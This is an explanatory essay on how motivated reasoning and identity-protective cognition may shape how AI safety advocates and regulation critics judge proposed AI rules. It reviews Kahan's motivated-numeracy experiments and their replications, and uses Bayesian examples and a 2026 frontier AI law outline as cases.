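# Motivated reasoning among AI safety advocates and critics judging proposed AI rules

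## What motivated reasoning is and who is arguing about AI rules

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion shapes how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. For example, a devoted coffee drinker who hears of a study that found coffee harmful looks for flaws that she would not have looked for if the study had found it harmless. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) uses a similar example, and lists capital punishment, gun control, climate change and Covid-19 among the topics on which psychologists have demonstrated the effect.

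The dispute over how strictly governments should regulate advanced AI seems a likely place to find motivated reasoning. Safety advocates favour binding rules because they expect serious harm without them. Critics of regulation expect such rules to do more harm than they prevent. The two sides often draw opposite lessons from the same incident or test result, and people on each side suspect the other of seeing what it wants to see. They may be right, but two people can also read the same evidence differently because they started from different beliefs, or agree about the evidence and want different things. It is hard to tell how much of the dispute comes from each of these causes, partly because no experiment so far seems to have measured motivated reasoning in the advocates and critics themselves. Psychologists have studied it in other people, mostly on other topics.

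### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Modern research on motivated reasoning relies on a 1990 paper by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda, "The Case for Motivated Reasoning". Kunda separated the accuracy goal, the wish to be right, from the directional goal, the wish to reach a particular answer. People with either goal may think hard, but those with an accuracy goal pick the method they believe is most likely to give the correct answer, while those with a directional goal use the memories, comparisons and standards of proof most likely to give the answer they want. Kunda also argued that because people like to feel objective, they settle on the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would look reasonable to an outsider.

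That limit probably constrains people less in arguments about AI than in most others. There is no track record to show whether AI systems will escape human control, and well-informed people disagree, so it is easy to find a respectable justification for almost any answer.

Some researchers treat wanting a particular answer and wanting to be right as opposite ends of a single scale, so that the more someone wants a given answer, the less she cares about being right. Hutmacher and colleagues think it more convincing to treat them as separate goals, both of which can be strong in the same person. If that is correct, an advocate's or critic's sincere concern for the truth is no evidence that she lacks a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular answer. In a broad usage, all reasoning counts as motivated, since everyone who reasons has some goal. From here on, the term has its narrower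 and more common meaning, which covers only cases where a directional goal outweighs the wish to be right and biases the result.

A directional goal in a policy dispute can come from several places, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

Psychologists have studied group identity more than any other motive behind motivated reasoning. People want to keep the respect of those they live and work with, and some conclusions put it at risk.

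People on both sides of the AI dispute also have financial and career reasons to favor certain conclusions. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of the 2026 US midterm elections, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a network of political committees that wants a single federal law to override state AI rules. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave $40 million to a nonprofit that wants binding rules on the leading developers. These donations show that the donors have something at stake, but not that the stake came before the belief, because people also spend money on what they already think.

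Attachment to earlier public statements is the least discussed of the three. Someone who has told an audience that catastrophe is near, or that the fear of it is a fantasy, faces embarrassment if she changes her mind. Yet some of the best-known people in the AI debate have changed theirs. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a leading voice for halting AI development, declared in 1998 that the meaning of life, for the time being, was to reach the "Singularity" (the point at which machine intelligence takes off) as fast as possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved in the opposite direction. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, he told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. These cases are conspicuous, and people who keep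 a position because they once stated it publicly are much harder to spot.

Whether the three are distinct is unsettled. On one view, discussed by Hutmacher and colleagues, money or enjoyment biases people only when it bears on how they see themselves. The coffee drinker defends coffee because she sees herself as a coffee drinker. Hutmacher and colleagues find it sensible to treat relevance to identity as the main predictor, but say this needs more testing, since experimenters have found similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self. In practice, the three can conflict when people judge AI. Justen describes safety researchers at Anthropic, many from circles that fear advanced AI, who have written openly about whether they should work at a company that builds it. Their friends may well want them to reach one conclusion and their employer another.

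### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues gave the name "identity-protective cognition" to motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. One citizen's opinion on climate policy has practically no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends, standing or a job if her group rejects it. She can therefore benefit from fitting the evidence to her group's view, even if everyone ends up worse off when millions do the same.

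Kahan's wider theory, cultural cognition, holds that people form beliefs about risk that fit their group's view of how society should be ordered. It builds on work by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Survey respondents are placed on two scales according to how much they agree with a series of statements. The first scale runs from hierarchy, the view that authority and rewards should follow rank and established roles, to equality, the view that such differences should be leveled. The second runs from individualism, the view that individuals should fend for themselves without collective interference, to community, the view that society should secure its members' welfare and may overrule individuals to do it. The theory predicts, for example, that hierarchical individualists will doubt environmental dangers, because admitting them would justify restrictions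 on industry, while egalitarian communitarians will readily believe in them. Kahan tested predictions like this in experiments on the American public.

American politics has not divided neatly along Kahan's scales over AI rules, although a law that lets the government stop a company from training an AI model ought to divide people at least on the individualism scale. In July 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and his allies tried to pass a moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Justen, the measure failed 99 to 1, and its opponents included Steve Bannon and Senator Rand Paul on the right and Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left. Those four would be far apart on Kahan's scales.

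The groups that matter in this dispute may be much smaller than the cultural blocs Kahan had in mind. Justen calls the AI camps "tribes" whose members share core beliefs about AI, feel camaraderie, and meet at the same events and on the same forums. Each tribe has its own status hierarchy, and he sees echo chambers and selective attention in all of them. These are his impressions rather than measurements, and he is not a neutral observer. He discloses that he works for a journalism centre whose funder is a major backer of AI safety work.

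### The camps

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides, and Gage counts six factions. The labels "advocate" and "critic" are useful for describing where a person stands on a given rule, but they describe communities poorly.

The advocates most worried about catastrophe come largely from two overlapping networks, LessWrong (an online forum on clear thinking that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good). They fear that AI systems will escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. They also argue persistently among themselves, often about Anthropic, which some see as the cautious developer the field needs and others as a hypocrite racing to build the technology it warns about.

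A second wing of advocates worries about harms that AI already causes, such as biased software, surveillance and poor conditions for the workers who label data. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, described a feud between these "ethicists" and the "doomers". Ethicists dismissed talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by technology companies to distract from present damage. Many doomers thought present damage trivial next to extinction. Both groups wanted regulation, and Arnold and Toner found much that both could support, including outside audits, incident tracking and clear liability. The two groups can also use the same word differently. According to the glossary in an earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*, "safety" means extinction risk to one faction and bias and discrimination to another. Gage also lists a faction of AI Populists,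 who worry more about who controls AI than about what it will do.

The critics are just as mixed. Libertarians and their allies in venture capital fear government power and argue that every delay causes deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Developers of open models, who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, fear rules that only a large company could obey. In July 2026, amid talk in Washington of banning such models, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter on the subject, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026).

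Others care most about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an Andreessen essay against safety regulation, which says "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China "wins global dominance". Both critics and advocates use the China argument. Justen points out that advocates want strict controls on chip exports in order to beat China, while much of the technology industry wants to sell chips freely for the same reason.

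Others doubt the more dramatic risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that AI is a transformative but normal technology, like electricity. The ethicists share much of this doubt and still want rules, so it does not by itself make someone a critic of regulation.

### Amodei's outline as a test case

A single concrete proposal makes all this easier to handle. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models in existence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

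1. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among others. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a defined administrative process.
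3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. After building a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. An agency would block models that cross set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

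The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) argues that the second and fifth principles together come close to a "license to train", and considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei would let states go further in most areas, and would not let companies avoid lawsuits by pointing to their compliance. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

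Advocates immediately disagreed about the plan. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports its first three principles and likes the idea of a wait, but wants a pause on AI research followed by a negotiated slowdown with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop the car. He directs much of his scorn at Anthropic's own first step, a voluntary 14-day wait.

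Critics have scrutinized Amodei's motives too. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responded to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that came before the outline. Karpf agreed that a commercial race is dangerous and observed that Amodei's company was winning it. Amodei himself mentions that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that protect his own firm. It is unclear whether a wait would help or hurt Anthropic financially. A wait delays a company's products, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence and could fit either possibility.

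### Questions of fact and questions of value

To judge the outline, a person has to answer questions of fact, which evidence could in principle settle even if it is thin today, and questions of value, which evidence cannot settle.

| Part of the outline | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Do developers' own assessments catch dangers in time? What do they cost? | How far should public safety override trade secrets? |
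| Testing and the power to block | How likely is a frontier model to cause mass harm without the rule? Can current tests pick out the dangerous ones? | How large a risk is "unacceptable"? Is it worse to block a safe model or to allow a dangerous one? |
| Embedded evaluators | Do outsiders find problems that staff miss? | How far may the state reach into a private company? |
| The 60-to-90-day wait | How much does it slow AI progress? Do companies use the time to make models safer? | How much delay in AI's benefits is a given cut in risk worth? |
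| Capability thresholds | Would Chinese developers catch up? | How much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead of an authoritarian state? |

Motivated reasoning, as defined above, can distort only the middle column, because it is a fault in how someone handles evidence. A libertarian who would accept a somewhat higher risk of disaster to keep the state out of private laboratories has not misread the evidence. She would be engaging in motivated reasoning if her dislike of the state led her to judge disaster less likely than the evidence warrants. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because "the risk is small" can be an estimate or a polite way of saying "I would accept it", and the speaker may not know which she means.

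Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at about four months. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results are far from independent, and neither covers the other four principles. Lifland also wants a pause, so a finding that the wait gains too little time suits him. That is a reason to check the model's assumptions, which anyone can do, but not to dismiss the estimate.

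Even if everyone accepted it, Gould and Bostock would still point out that four months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might gain. A critic could reply that four months is a long time for patients waiting for a cure. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei still wants the wait.

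## How group identity changes the reading of evidence

Psychologists who study identity-protective cognition cannot observe motives directly, so they infer them from patterns in people's judgments. They give people from different groups the same information, change one detail that matters to the groups but does not affect the strength of the evidence, and check whether people's judgments change with it. Dan Kahan and his colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind. The participants in those experiments and in later replications were students or members of the general public, and none of the experiments concerned AI.

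Two claims came out of this research. The first is that people tend to read evidence in the way that suits their group, and the second is that people who reason well do this more, because they are better at finding arguments for the answer they want. The second claim matters a good deal for the AI dispute because many of the advocates and critics are researchers, engineers, economists or lawyers, who presumably read a table of figures more easily than most people. If skill makes the bias worse, they are the people least likely to converge when new evidence arrives.

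### Nanotechnology, scientists and a protest

In the late 2000s, few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In opinion polls, the few who said they did were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks, and many commentators concluded that the public would come to like it as people learned more. Kahan's team tested this on about 1,850 people. Some read a balanced account of the risks and benefits before judging which were greater, and others judged without it. The readers did not react in the uniform way the commentators expected, according to *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, a summary by Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project.

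The researchers described the split in a brief published by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009). Compared with people who had read nothing, hierarchical individualists who read the account saw mainly benefits, and egalitarian communitarians who read it saw mainly risks. The researchers also explained that people who already knew about nanotechnology tended to be hierarchical individualists, so the polls may have shown only which kind of person takes an early interest in a new technology.

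A fair briefing may not settle a dispute over AI rules, because each group may dwell on a different half of a balanced account. Both groups can still be reasoning well, since even experts often find it hard to say how to weigh the risks of a new technology against its benefits, as Connor, Sullivan and colleagues note in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2020).

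People who cannot weigh the evidence themselves can rely on experts, but they first have to decide who counts as an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) studied how a large, nationally representative sample of American adults made that decision. Participants imagined a friend who was trying to understand a disputed subject, such as climate change, asking them whether the scientist who wrote a certain book was knowledgeable and trustworthy. In the example given in *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010), the scientist had a doctorate from one major university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers kept the credentials the same and varied whether the scientist thought the risk was high or low.

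The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, gives some of the results. When the author called global warming a high risk, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When he called it a low risk, 86% of hierarchical individualists accepted him as one. When an author called concealed handguns very dangerous, 80% of egalitarian communitarians accepted the author as an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists.

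So people in both groups can sincerely believe that they follow the experts. Well-qualified people stand on several sides of the AI dispute too, and the same habit of trusting experts who share one's view would let each camp believe that the real experts agree with it. Bias may not explain all of this, since someone who is already confident about a question has some reason to trust an author less for giving what she thinks is the wrong answer.

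In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, David Hoffman and colleagues asked about 200 American adults to act as jurors and watch the same video of a demonstration that the police had broken up. The researchers told half of them that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that they were outside a military recruitment center, protesting against the rule that barred openly gay people from serving. Participants with opposing values disagreed sharply about whether the demonstrators had blocked and threatened passers-by. Participants with the same values also disagreed if they had heard about different causes.

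That result is harder to excuse than the nanotechnology result, because the jurors were reporting facts rather than weighing pros and cons. Still, one viewer can reasonably see a threat where another sees a loud argument. To show that people were making a clear error, the researchers needed a question with one right answer.

### One table with two labels

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2017, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues based a question on a small table of results from an invented study. In one version, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes, and the table showed how many patients had got better or worse after two weeks with and without it.

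| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298, or 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128, or 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, so they had to work out whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who did not.

Of the patients who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Two shortcuts make the cream seem to work. One is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, which leaves out the patients who went without the cream, most of whom also recovered. The other is to compare the 223 with the 107 who got better without the cream, which overlooks the fact that the cream group was more than twice as large. Earlier research had shown that most people take one of these shortcuts, and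 Kahan's team chose the numbers so that either one would give the wrong answer.

Each participant saw one of four versions of the problem. Two were about the cream and used the same numbers, but the researchers swapped the column headings so that the cream worked in one version and not in the other. The other two were about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone up or down. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others. These figures favor gun control, but a reader who looks only at the 223 cities where crime rose will think the opposite.

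The skin cream version shows how well people read the table when their group has nothing at stake. The gun versions use the same numbers and need the same arithmetic, so if people do worse on them, or if Democrats and Republicans start to differ, the label must be responsible. Swapping the headings produces one gun table whose correct reading pleases supporters of gun control and another whose correct reading pleases opponents. This lets the researchers distinguish partisan bias from one party being worse at arithmetic.

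With this design, Kahan's team tested two explanations of political disputes against each other. Under the "Science Comprehension Thesis", people disagree about risks because many of them cannot follow the evidence. Under the "Identity-protective Cognition Thesis", they can follow it well enough, but loyalty to their group interferes with their judgment. Both theories predict that people who are good with numbers will do better on the skin cream problem, but they make different predictions about guns. If ignorance causes the dispute, Democrats and Republicans who can read the table should agree about what it shows, and the gap between the parties should shrink as their skill rises. A gap that grows with skill would count heavily against the ignorance theory, because it would mean that the people best able to find the right answer were using their ability for some other purpose.

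### The original result

The team recruited 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in the spring of 2013. Participants took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to work with quantitative information, and got 3.7 questions right on average. Across the four versions of the table, 59% chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Even in the more numerate half, only 48% read the skin cream table correctly. In the top tenth, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun tables correctly.

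Politics had no meaningful effect on how people read the skin cream tables, but it had a large effect on how they read the gun tables. Among participants who scored seven on the numeracy test, partisans who would like the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would dislike it. Among participants who scored three, the gap was 25 points.

The partisan gap widened with numeracy because numeracy clearly helped people read the table only when the correct answer suited their politics. When the table showed crime rising under the ban, highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those with low numeracy. When it showed crime falling, the advantage for highly numerate liberal Democrats was 32 points. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantage was 3 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats,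 and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Kahan and colleagues think that people stop analysing evidence when their first impression pleases them. A numerate Democrat who glances at a table and sees that a gun ban seems to have cut crime has no reason to check. If the ban seems to have failed, she does the division and discovers that it worked. A less numerate Democrat would also welcome that result but does not manage to work it out. The researchers therefore reject the simpler idea that participants just ticked the answer their party preferred, because then the less numerate would have done as well as the more numerate whenever the right answer was the welcome one.

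If this is correct, better science education will not end such disputes. The researchers concluded that the only remedy is to keep questions of fact from becoming signs of group membership.

The result called for caution even before anyone tried to repeat the experiment. The 45 and 25 points are a statistical model's predictions for typical partisans, not simple averages. The 20-point difference between them has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as low as 4 or as high as 36. Skill also mattered little until people reached the upper end of the numeracy test. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more, roughly 110 people spread over four versions of the problem.

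Kahan and colleagues were surprised to find that participants, whatever their politics, were about 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed crime rising under the ban. They suspect that many people on both sides already expected a ban to fail. If so, ordinary expectations caused some of the errors, and their effect is hard to separate from that of group loyalty.

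### The quarrel over replication

Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017) was the first prominent challenge to motivated numeracy. They gave participants a series of these tables and reported general effects of motivated reasoning, but said that they had "failed to replicate" the effect of numeracy. Kahan objected that their study could not have found it. Brandt (2017), a psychologist writing on the website of Kahan's research group, largely agreed and judged that the study revealed "not much" about motivated numeracy. The participants were 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative. Testing each student on several tables made it easier to compare tables, but it could not make up for having almost no conservatives and a narrow range of ability.

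The emails that followed appear in a 2018 blog post, *Failure of failure to replicate*. The two researchers at first conceded that "replication" was the wrong word, or at least needed qualifying. When Kahan asked them to correct the published paper, Sloman replied that he was not taking the claim back and that Kahan should feel honored by the attention. Kahan complained that if he had to defend the study himself, readers would discount his defense as self-serving. He was probably right, and people who study motivated reasoning have as much at stake in their own findings as anyone else.

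Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters then wrote a reply, summarized on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, that described the student study's weaknesses and reported their own successful replication with 1,596 participants. Connor and colleagues list three more successful replications by other teams. Washburn and Skitka (1,347 participants) found the effect among both liberals and conservatives on guns, health care reform, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood found it in three studies about firearms, and Nurse and Grant found it among 504 Australians who read tables about climate change.

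The replication record looked good in 2020. But in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one successful replication by an independent team (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results. Connor and colleagues say in their abstract that they "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect," but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand classed their experiment as a failure.

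The two teams agree about the data but use the same name for different claims. Connor and colleagues mean that participants misread tables that went against their politics. Stagnaro and colleagues mean that numerate participants did so more than others, which Connor and colleagues did not find. Using one name for both claims creates some of the apparent conflict in this literature. Support for the two claims differs so much that it makes no sense to judge them together.

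### Does skill make the bias worse?

Connor and colleagues moved the test to Europe and replaced the gun law with a stricter entry policy for immigrants, which appeared either to raise or to lower radicalization. They measured political outlook on Kahan's two scales instead of by party. They had planned for 1,600 participants but could pay for only 746, most of them British. Participants with egalitarian and communitarian views generally read the tables better than others, but they did worse when the correct answer was that the stricter policy had reduced radicalization. Hierarchical and individualist participants did better on that table. This bias did not grow with numeracy on either scale, and the estimates of that effect were far from statistically significant.

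That result is weaker evidence against the claim about skill than it seems. Connor and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. Their numeracy test had only seven questions, and participants answered 5.4 correctly on average, so it could not separate the very able from the fairly able, which is where Kahan's team saw the difference. All participants also spent ten minutes researching their topic online before they saw the table. The researchers hoped this would weaken the bias, but without a comparison group that skipped the research, they could not tell whether it did.

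Persson and colleagues followed in 2021 with a preregistered replication, committing to a design and analysis before they collected the data. Their sample was large enough to give them a fair chance of detecting the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues class the result as mixed, and other researchers cite it as a failure to replicate the original finding.

The experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues is the most thorough so far. Kahan and Peters had blamed earlier failures to replicate on small samples that did not represent Americans. Stagnaro's team therefore used a panel recruited to mirror the US population, and checked with one of the original authors that it was good enough. They tested 2,355 people, twice as many as the original study, and preregistered the analysis. Each participant saw a table with the same numbers Kahan's team had used, presented as data on one of five topics: gun control,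 health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

People with higher numeracy scores read the tables more accurately, and their advantage was about the same whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original study's topic, the result leaned in the opposite direction from that study's finding. Less numerate participants were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, while the difference among more numerate participants was 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern resembled the original only on taxes, and that could easily have been chance.

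In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants judged two fictitious studies. More numerate participants were better at telling the studies apart. Numeracy did not significantly change how far participants' judgments leaned toward their own attitudes, but the researchers call this result inconclusive.

Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, used news messages instead of tables. Their 504 British participants gave almost 5,000 ratings and favored congenial messages on both political and non-political topics. The researchers also measured cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first answer before trusting it, and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Neither seems more than weakly related to the bias. On political topics, the evidence leaned toward more reflective people being slightly less biased,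 while the result for inhibitory control was inconclusive.

Surveys are the best remaining support for the claim that more skilled reasoners are more biased toward their group's position. Kahan and colleagues cite several in which the Americans who understood science best were the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that people with higher cognitive reflection scores also divided more sharply along religious lines over evolution. But these surveys recorded what people believed, not how they read evidence, and well-informed people may simply have heard more of their own side's arguments. Researchers have also generalized about attitudes to science as a whole from a few disputes, mainly climate change, evolution and vaccines, which are famous partly because people divide over them so stubbornly.

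The claim that skill makes the bias worse is therefore poorly supported. It could still be true for some topics, or for people whose ability is far above the range these tests measure, and the AI camps probably include a few such people. But in the largest and most careful test, more able people were more accurate whether or not they liked the answer. The same test also found that numeracy did not reduce the effect of politics on people's answers. An engineer judging AI rules will probably make fewer mistakes than a less numerate person, but nothing in this research suggests that her mistakes will be less partisan.

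### How far the bias itself holds up

Several studies support the claim that group identity biases how people read evidence. Ballarini and Sloman found signs of motivated reasoning in a student sample, Connor and colleagues found them in Europe, and Borghi and colleagues found them with news messages. Stagnaro and colleagues found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Accounting for participants' prior beliefs about the topic reduced this gap only to 8.1 points, although researchers still dispute whether prior beliefs can explain results like these.

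An effect of 9 points is modest. The original experiment found much larger gaps of 25 and 45 points, but the figures are not strictly comparable, because Kahan's team calculated theirs for people with clear political loyalties, while Stagnaro and colleagues averaged over their whole sample. Most people get the question wrong anyway, and politics seems to change a minority of answers.

Group identity does not bias how people read evidence on every political subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes an experiment that gave 1,114 people tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, all of which had divided Democrats and Republicans during the pandemic. Members of the two parties read the tables almost identically. They may have wanted the right answer more because their own health was involved, but the experiment did not test that.

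Kahan's own theory allows for exceptions of this kind. He and his colleagues stress that very few factual questions become symbols of group loyalty, and that Americans do not divide along political lines over antibiotics or the health risk of cell phones. In a later experiment, the team tried to create such a symbol. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, a general sample of Americans did not divide over the Zika virus after reading neutral information, but did after reading material that linked Zika to global warming. When the material linked the virus to illegal immigration instead, the two sides reversed positions.

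Facts about AI may not yet be tied to group identity, at least for the general public, and the Senate's vote on the state-law moratorium did not follow party lines. An experimenter who sorted people by party, or by Kahan's two scales, might find little sign that they read evidence about AI in ways that protect their group identity. That result would not show whether safety advocates and critics of regulation do, but it should be possible to sort people by those camps instead. An experimenter could relabel the rows of the original table as AI companies that did or did not wait 60 days before using a new model to develop its successor, and the columns as companies whose safety incidents rose or fell. Both camps would then face the same arithmetic, with the headings swapped for half of each camp.

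## Telling motivated reasoning from honest disagreement

Even if advocates and critics read such a table differently, the experimenter would not know why. An advocate might get the answer wrong because she wants waiting periods to work. Or she might have good reason to think they work, and so not check a result that matched what she expected. Only the first is motivated reasoning. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued for decades about how to tell the two apart, and some have designed experiments that can. The participants in those experiments were students, online workers and other members of the public, not people who campaign for or against AI rules.

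### Two readers of one report

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It needs the person's prior, which is the probability she gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

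Suppose an advocate thinks there is an 80% chance that mandatory testing of AI models prevents serious incidents, which is odds of 4 to 1. A critic thinks there is a 20% chance, or 1 to 4. Both read a report that concludes testing works. If studies like this one reach a favorable conclusion 75% of the time when a policy works and 25% of the time when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 75 divided by 25, or 3. The advocate's odds rise to 12 to 1, which is 92%, and the critic's rise to 3 to 4, which is 43%.

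Neither has made a mistake. Both moved in the direction of the evidence, the critic by more points than the advocate, and they still disagree because they started so far apart. The critic could honestly go on opposing the rule, since she still thinks testing is more likely than not to fail.

Now suppose both are biased. The advocate treats the report as stronger than it is and uses a ratio of 6, while the critic finds reasons to dismiss it and uses a ratio of 1. The advocate ends at 96% and the critic at 20%.

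A second critic also starts at 20%, but she doesn't want testing to fail. She believes that the report's authors work for a group that campaigns for testing and would have published a favorable report whatever they found. If she is right, the report was equally likely whether or not testing works, so the correct ratio is 1 and she should stay at 20%. Even if she thought there was only a 50% chance that the authors would have done this, the ratio would be 1.4 and she would rise only to 26%.

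| Reader | Before | Likelihood ratio used | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate, unbiased | 80% | 3 | 92% |
| Critic, unbiased | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Advocate who inflates the report | 80% | 6 | 96% |
| Critic who dismisses the report because she dislikes it | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Critic who sincerely distrusts its authors | 20% | 1 | 20% |

The last two critics started with the same belief, read the same report and ended with the same belief, so nobody could tell from those numbers which of them had reasoned badly.

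Sincere distrust can still be mistaken. *Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advicetaking* examines Americans who discounted advice from supporters of the other party. If they had simply disliked taking such advice, a larger reward for accuracy should have made them use more of it, but it did not. Democrats in particular wrongly believed that members of their own party were better at the task. Participants changed their minds substantially after feedback suggested that the other side was competent. A critic who distrusts a report because of a similar mistaken belief needs information about its authors, and an appeal to be less biased would probably do little.

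Honest readers can even move in opposite directions on the same evidence. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, a 2014 paper by the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, shows that this can happen when people hold different background beliefs about what produces the evidence. Suppose testers find almost nothing wrong in the first year of mandatory testing. The advocate believes that developers clean up their models before a test they know is coming, so she takes the lack of findings as a sign that the rule works. The critic believes that the tests are crude, so he takes it as a sign that they miss things. If she starts at 80% and uses a ratio of 2, and he starts at 20% and uses a ratio of one half, they move to 89% and 11%, and both have followed Bayes' rule exactly.

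### The death penalty study

The most famous evidence that people twist what they read comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They wrote that people with strong opinions tend to accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. Guess and Coppock (2020) described the procedure in detail and repeated it.

Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favor and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student saw the result first, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. The students rated how well done and how convincing each study was, on scales from −8 to 8, and reported how much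 their own views had changed.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favored deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. After reading everything, supporters said they had become more supportive, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents more opposed, by 1.7. Reading the same mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two groups further apart.

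The gap in the ratings is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If half of all studies are sound and always right, and the other half are flawed and right only half the time, then studies overall are right 75% of the time, as in the testing example. By Bayes' rule, a reader who is 80% sure that a policy works should then conclude that a study supporting it has a 62% chance of being sound and a study opposing it has a 29% chance. He can rate the two studies differently without wishing for either conclusion, because he has reason to suspect a study that contradicts what he thinks he knows.

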